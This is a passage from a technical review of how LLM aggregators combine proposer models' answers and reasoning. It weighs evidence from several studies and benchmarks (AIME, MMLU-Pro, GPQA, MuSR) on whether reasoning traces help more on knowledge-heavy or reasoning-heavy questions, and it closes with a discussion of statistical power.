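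The missing-fact hypothesis is that an aggregator gains most from information it lacks. Suppose a question asks for the pH of an acetic acid solution, and the aggregator knows the method but not the acid's dissociation constant. A proposer's written reasoning includes the constant, so the aggregator can redo the calculation. It couldn't do this with only the final answer, 2.9. If the hypothesis is right, seeing proposers' reasoning should help most on knowledge-heavy benchmarks, except on questions like the one about the treaty, where the final answer is the missing fact.

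Few experiments have varied the aggregator's input on both kinds of benchmark, and the other evidence is less direct. In the earlier Qwen3-4B experiment, showing the aggregator a peer's written solution along with its answer produced small gains on medical and science questions and a small loss on grade-school arithmetic. This is the reverse of what the checking hypothesis predicts, but all the differences could be due to chance.

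### Recognizing facts that a model can't recall

Recognition may be more useful than the checking hypothesis suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact when asked for it and whether it could judge if a proposed answer was right. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to state the facts. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models also lost the ability to state the invented facts sooner than the ability to judge answers about them.

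Large commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the best-known facts, the models could both state the answer and judge whether a given answer was correct. For some less well-known facts, they could judge an answer but not state it, and for the most obscure facts they could do neither.

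A proposer's answer is most useful when the aggregator could not have produced it but can recognize it as correct. The aggregator cannot do this for very obscure facts, so it must rely on the vote or on how convincing the text is. Recognition can also fail when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. An aggregator that behaves this way could accept two contradictory proposals.

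The models in these tests judged short claims without supporting arguments. The results therefore suggest that final answers may be enough for simple recall questions, but the tests didn't measure what reasoning would add.

The benchmark's format also matters. A multiple-choice question already lists the right answer, so an aggregator can recognize it without any proposers. With an open question, the aggregator may not see the right answer until a proposer mentions it. Two benchmarks that test the same facts could therefore give different results for aggregation just because one lists options.

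### How a model uses another model's trace

An aggregator can use a trace without checking it, by copying its answer or by continuing from where it stops. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these uses in *Reasoning that Travels* by showing four weaker models the private thinking of three stronger open models, including Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. A script cut each trace into ten parts, and the weaker models answered the question after seeing the first part, the first two parts and so on. In one version they had to answer immediately, and in the other they could continue reasoning first.

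The benchmarks were AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which each answer has many parts. The last two columns of the table show how often the weaker model first gave the right answer before the complete right answer had appeared in the trace. They count only cases where the stronger model was right and the weaker one gave the right answer at least once.

| Benchmark | Weaker models alone | Stronger models alone | Right before the answer appeared, replying immediately | Right before the answer appeared, reasoning further |
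| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 34% | 77% | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57% | 80% | 64.4% | – |
| ZebraLogic | 26% | 89% | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, models that had to reply immediately almost never succeeded until the answer appeared in the trace, so they were mostly copying it. When they could reason further, they succeeded before that point in 88% of cases. Some of these early successes didn't depend on the trace, because the weaker models can solve 34% of the problems alone, nearly half of what the stronger models solve. But 88% is well above half, so an unfinished derivation does seem to help a model that can continue it.

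On MMLU-Pro, the weaker models' own knowledge mattered more. Their scores differed before they had seen any of the trace, and the better ones stayed ahead until they had seen nearly all of it. The 64.4% is poor evidence that partial reasoning helped, since it includes questions the models could answer without the trace and some lucky guesses.

With complete traces, the weaker models came within half a point of the stronger ones on AIME and MMLU-Pro, and within 4 points on ZebraLogic. The traces added about 42 points on AIME, 22 on MMLU-Pro and 59 on ZebraLogic. The larger gains on AIME and ZebraLogic do not clearly support the checking hypothesis, because the weaker models had more to gain on those benchmarks. They could also have made the same gains by copying the final answers. Cheng and colleagues did not test final answers alone, and with only one trace per question, the weaker model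 had no conflicting proposals to compare.

### A mathematics aggregator on other subjects

The Sample Set Aggregator, the small model that beat majority voting in mathematics, did not reliably beat it in other subjects. Qi and colleagues tested the model on ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA without further training. The table shows the three versions with 3 billion parameters: one trained with reinforcement learning, one with worked examples and one with both.

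| Method | Five mathematics sets | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 45.5% | 88.7% | 43.6% | 62.4% |
| Majority vote over five | 49.7% | 91.4% | 49.2% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.1% | 89.0% | 39.8% | 64.6% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 91.8% | 50.4% | 63.9% |
| Worked examples only | 48.1% | 92.1% | 51.4% | 66.2% |

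The version that did best in mathematics did worst on MMLU-Pro, where it scored below a single attempt. The version trained only on worked examples scored below the vote in mathematics and 2.2 points above it on MMLU-Pro. If the kind of question explained the results, all three versions should have lost ground to the vote on MMLU-Pro, but this one gained ground.

Training probably explains more of the difference. All three versions trained only on mathematics, and the one that used reinforcement learning alone had stopped writing out its reasoning. It may have learned shortcuts for choosing among mathematical answers that failed on questions about law or biology. The versions that trained on worked examples learned to compare the solutions in writing, which could also help in other subjects. Size mattered too, since a version with half a billion parameters and the same worked examples scored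 only 25.8% on MMLU-Pro.

On TruthfulQA, none of the training methods beat the vote consistently across model sizes. The best score was 67.1%, less than a point above the vote and well within the margin of error for 817 questions. This result fits the checking hypothesis, because a small aggregator may have learned the same popular misconceptions as the proposers and so miss the error in a solution that repeats them. An aggregator trained on such questions might do better, but nobody has tested that here.

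### Votes and model aggregators on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose aggregators, so their comparison avoids the problem of training on one subject. Eight models answered each question with five different prompts, giving 40 proposals per question. The researchers tried several kinds of vote and two aggregating models, Aya and AceReason. The aggregators usually read five proposals, each with its reasoning, its answer and the proposer's known accuracy. One benchmark, CLadder, asks yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The table gives the best result for each approach when all eight models could contribute and the aggregator read either five proposals or shortened versions of all 40.

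| Benchmark | Options | Best vote | Best with Aya | Best with AceReason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLadder | 2 | 81.6% | – | 81.2% |
| AIME and similar problems | 5 | 64.4% | 65.8% | 50.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to 10 | 76.2% | 52.4% | 76.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that votes are competitive on CLadder, that aggregators do better on the other two benchmarks, and that this shows the value of the proposers' reasoning. But one aggregator beats the vote by only 1.4 points on AIME and 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, and the other scores 14 and 24 points below it. Each aggregator's figure is also the best of several ways of choosing proposals. With three well-chosen proposals, Aya scored higher on AIME, at 71.4%, 7 points above the vote. The paper also reports 79.6% with four proposals, but the table with that figure may be for another benchmark, because it lists Aya at 74.6% when reading all 40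 proposals, compared with about 65% in the other AIME tables.

Neither hypothesis fits these results well. CLadder requires a lot of reasoning, yet reading the reasoning was no better than voting there. The choice of aggregator mattered far more than the choice of benchmark. Aya did well on AIME although it solved only about 25% of the problems alone, so it must have relied heavily on the proposals. It may have used their reasoning or weighted their answers by the accuracies in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an aggregator that saw only the answers and accuracies.

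Their version of AIME also differs from the real competition. It has about 1,600 problems, and each lists the right answer beside four random whole numbers up to 1,000. A proposer that makes a typical mistake will usually get a number that is not on the list, which signals an error. Proposers that make the same mistake can't all vote for the resulting wrong answer unless it is listed. Both effects should raise the vote's accuracy.

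The weighted votes may not have used the best weights. Zhang and colleagues describe weighting each vote by ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is correct for two options. Nearly all of their proposers were right less than half the time on AIME, so the formula would give those proposers negative weights and count their votes against their own answers. The reported 64.4% is too high for that, so the program presumably did something else. With five options, the correct weight is ln[4*p*/(1 − *p*)], or 1.39 for a proposer with 50% accuracy and 0.29 for one with 25%. Using these weights might have closed the 1.4-point gap.

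### Counting steps instead of answers

A program can also use the reasoning without having a model judge it. *Reasoning Consensus* describes a method that counts how many traces contain each step, then favors the answer with the best-supported steps.

Four open models each write three traces. Another model breaks each trace into steps, such as facts and inferences, and records which steps lead to which. A program then merges steps with the same meaning. If α(*c*) is the share of traces that contain step *c*, a starting fact gets the weight α(*c*). A later step gets the weight

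*W*(*c*) = α(*c*) · max over *h* of φ(*h*)

where each *h* is one set of earlier steps from which some trace derived *c*, and φ(*h*) is the average weight of the steps in that set. The method treats each answer as a last step and returns the one with the highest weight.

Suppose all 12 traces start from the same fact, which has a weight of 1. Five of them derive the same intermediate step and answer B. The other seven answer A, but reach it through three different intermediate steps, which appear in three, two and two traces. The best-supported route to A gives it a weight of 7/12 × 3/12 = 0.146, and B gets 5/12 × 5/12 = 0.174, so B wins although A has more votes.

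The table compares this method with a majority vote over the same 12 traces and with Mixture-of-Agents, in which the models read one another's full responses. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Reasoning Consensus | Mixture-of-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARA (applying US tax law) | 85.9% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.2% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| MedBullets (clinical cases) | 67.7% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
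| MuSR, murder mysteries | 66.7% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| MuSR, object placement | 52.0% | 52.3% | 47.1% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 67.6% | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 85.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Reasoning Consensus beat the vote by less than 2 points on each of the three benchmarks that require applying expert knowledge. It scored about the same as the vote on the three MuSR sets, which test reasoning about short stories, and a point lower on FOLIO, where the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. In one of the three runs, it scored 60.6% on GPQA Diamond against the vote's 58.1%, a difference of five questions, and 84.7% on FOLIO against the vote's 85.2%, a difference of one question.

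Across the expert benchmarks, only the method was right in 58 cases and only the vote was right in 33. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.011, but the calculation counts the same question up to three times, once for each run, which overstates the certainty. On FOLIO the counts were 7 and 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how much correct traces have in common. On expert questions, these traces tend to cite the same facts and rules. On MuSR, they follow different routes, so their support is scattered. On FOLIO, the method did worst when the right answer was "uncertain", losing nine questions to the vote and gaining one. There are many ways to show that a conclusion is neither proved nor disproved, so the correct traces share few steps.

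This suggests that reasoning can contain useful information on knowledge-heavy questions, contrary to a strict version of the checking hypothesis. But the method doesn't check reasoning steps or extract facts from them. It favors repeated reasoning, even when the repeated part is a shared mistake. Several independent lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer could be better evidence than a single common one.

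Mixture-of-Agents is closer to an ordinary aggregator, and its results don't split by knowledge and reasoning. It beat the vote by more than 5 points on GPQA Diamond, clinical cases and murder mysteries, but lost to it by 5 points on object placement, which is part of the same reasoning benchmark as murder mysteries. The gains could also come from the models attempting the questions again, since the comparison doesn't include a condition where they solve the questions afresh.

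### Voting and consensus after a discussion

One experiment seems to directly contradict the checking hypothesis. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that reaching agreement through discussion worked better on knowledge benchmarks and that voting worked better on reasoning benchmarks. If agreement depends on the arguments and voting only counts answers, arguments seem to be most useful on knowledge questions.

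But Kaesberg and colleagues were comparing two rules for ending a discussion, consensus and voting, and neither rule gives the models less of the reasoning. Three copies of Llama 3 8B discussed each question as different experts, such as a doctor and a scientist. Under consensus, the discussion ended when enough of them agreed on an answer. Under voting, they talked for three rounds and then voted among the proposed answers.

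| Benchmark | One model, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The figures are averages over several versions of each rule. They are accuracies in percent, except on SQuAD 2.0, where the score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

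Voting's average advantage on reasoning benchmarks is 13.2 points, but almost all of it comes from MuSR and SQuAD 2.0. On StrategyQA, the difference is 0.2 points. SQuAD 2.0 is an odd choice of reasoning benchmark, since the task is to find an answer in a passage or recognize that there isn't one. Consensus did better on the passages without an answer.

Consensus did no better than a single model on MuSR, so the result there needs another explanation. If each mystery has two suspects, guessing would score 50%, so a score of 28% would mean that many replies named neither suspect. Voting may have helped mainly by making the models pick one of the proposed answers.

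Discussions also lasted longer under voting, with an average of 3.4 rounds before a vote succeeded, compared with 1.4 before consensus. On StrategyQA, longer discussions slightly lowered accuracy, so consensus may have done better on the knowledge benchmarks partly because its discussions were shorter. Its gains on those benchmarks average 2.8 points, and the GPQA scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

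### Answer options and lucky guesses

Knowledge benchmarks are usually multiple-choice and mathematics benchmarks usually are not, so a difference in results between them may come from the answer format. A plain vote is harder to beat when there are more possible answers, as the vote weights showed earlier.

The format also affects pass@*k*. If five proposers guess independently, at least one is right 97% of the time with two options, 76% with four, 41% with ten, and 0.5% when the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Real attempts are not independent guesses, but a right answer is much more likely to be luck on a multiple-choice test than on a test with so many possible answers.

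Correct guesses often come with bad reasoning. A careful aggregator that reads the reasoning might find the mistake and reject the right answer, whereas one that reads only answers might keep it. Reasoning can therefore appear less useful on a multiple-choice benchmark even when the aggregator judges it well. An experimenter could test this by removing the options from the questions, or by counting a proposal as correct only if its reasoning is also sound.

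### Room for improvement

An aggregator can gain little from choosing among the proposals if the vote's accuracy is already close to pass@*k*. This is why the Sample Set Aggregator's results vary widely even within mathematics. The table uses the 3-billion-parameter version trained only with reinforcement learning.

| Problem set | Vote | Pass@5 | Room above the vote | Aggregator's gain | Share of room gained |
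| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 95.5% | 3.8 points | 1.6 points | 42% |
| MATH | 68.2% | 78.0% | 9.8 | 8.6 | 88% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 50% |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5% | 67.5% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Olympiad problems | 31.0% | 41.1% | 10.1 | 8.8 | 87% |

The gain on AMC is six times the gain on GSM8K, but the aggregator closed a similar share of the gap on both. The high shares on MATH and the olympiad problems may be partly an artifact, because the extraction program missed some right answers in the solutions, which would lower both the vote and pass@5. Qi and colleagues don't report pass@5 for MMLU-Pro or TruthfulQA, so we can't tell whether the aggregator closed less of the gap there or had a smaller gap to close.

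When the proposers are strong models, an aggregator has less room to improve on their answers on every benchmark. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters, using long private thinking, scored 84% on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 and 81% on a subset of MMLU-Pro. Most of the aggregation experiments used weaker models than this. Proposers that are right 84% of the time miss about five problems in a set of 30, so an aggregator can improve only on those five, which may also be unusual.

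### The aggregator's own ability

Whether an aggregator can check a derivation depends on the aggregator as well as the derivation. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gained by judging their own solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained nothing with nearly all the judging methods, although they could solve some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they reasoned before judging, but some medium-sized models did not gain when they gave their verdict as a multiple-choice answer.

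For the smallest models, then, a mathematical solution was no easier to check than an unfamiliar fact. A larger model may be able to follow the solution and recognize the fact. The choice of aggregator can therefore matter a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AceReason led Aya by 24 points on MMLU-Pro but trailed it by 16 on AIME. Testing only one of these aggregators would have suggested a large difference between the benchmarks, but the direction of that difference would have depended on which one was tested.

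*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* tested how well models judge reasoning on both kinds of benchmark in its experiment on early and late answers. Replacing complete traces with summaries made the models' choices slightly more accurate on MuSR and less accurate on MMLU-Pro. The checking hypothesis would predict the opposite, since a summary leaves out steps that a reader could check. However, the samples were probably too small to show much.

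### How many questions an experiment needs

A benchmark's score would change somewhat with a different sample of similar questions. If a method's true accuracy is *p* and the benchmark has *n* questions, the standard error of its score is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

Two methods tested on the same questions usually get many of the same ones right, so the difference between their scores can be less uncertain than this. If the methods have the same true accuracy and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of the questions, the standard error of the difference is √(*d*/*n*). The last column of the table assumes that *d* is 20%.

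| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of a score at 50% accuracy | Standard error of a difference between two methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 points | 8.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is unlikely to explain it. That is about 16 points on one year of AIME, 6 on GPQA Diamond and 1 on MMLU-Pro. Even if reasoning helped equally on both, a 3-point gain would be convincing on MMLU-Pro but could easily be due to chance on AIME.

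Running each problem many times removes most of the randomness in the models' replies, but it can't make up for AIME having only 30 problems. To show that reasoning helps more on AIME than on MMLU-Pro, an experimenter has to compare the gains on the two benchmarks, and the difference between them is at least as uncertain as the AIME gain itself.

### Benchmarks that mix knowledge and reasoning

Researchers disagree about which benchmarks test knowledge and which test reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues treat MMLU-Pro as a knowledge benchmark, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a reasoning benchmark. GPQA Diamond is just as hard to classify. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes it as requiring both specialist knowledge and step-by-step reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) uses it to complement AIME because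 it tests conceptual and factual reasoning, while AIME tests calculation.

A chemistry question in GPQA might require a fact about a reaction and then several steps to work out its product. One aggregator may lack the fact, while another may have it but make a mistake in the steps. Knowledge then limits the first aggregator on this question and reasoning limits the second, so an average over the whole benchmark can hide opposite effects.

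Researchers could instead classify individual questions for each aggregator. They could give it the facts it needs without any reasoning steps, and in a separate test give it more time to think. A question is knowledge-heavy for that model if only the facts help, and reasoning-heavy if only the extra time helps. Researchers could then test the two hypotheses by comparing answers-only, reasoning-only and combined input within each group, using the same format, proposers and aggregator.
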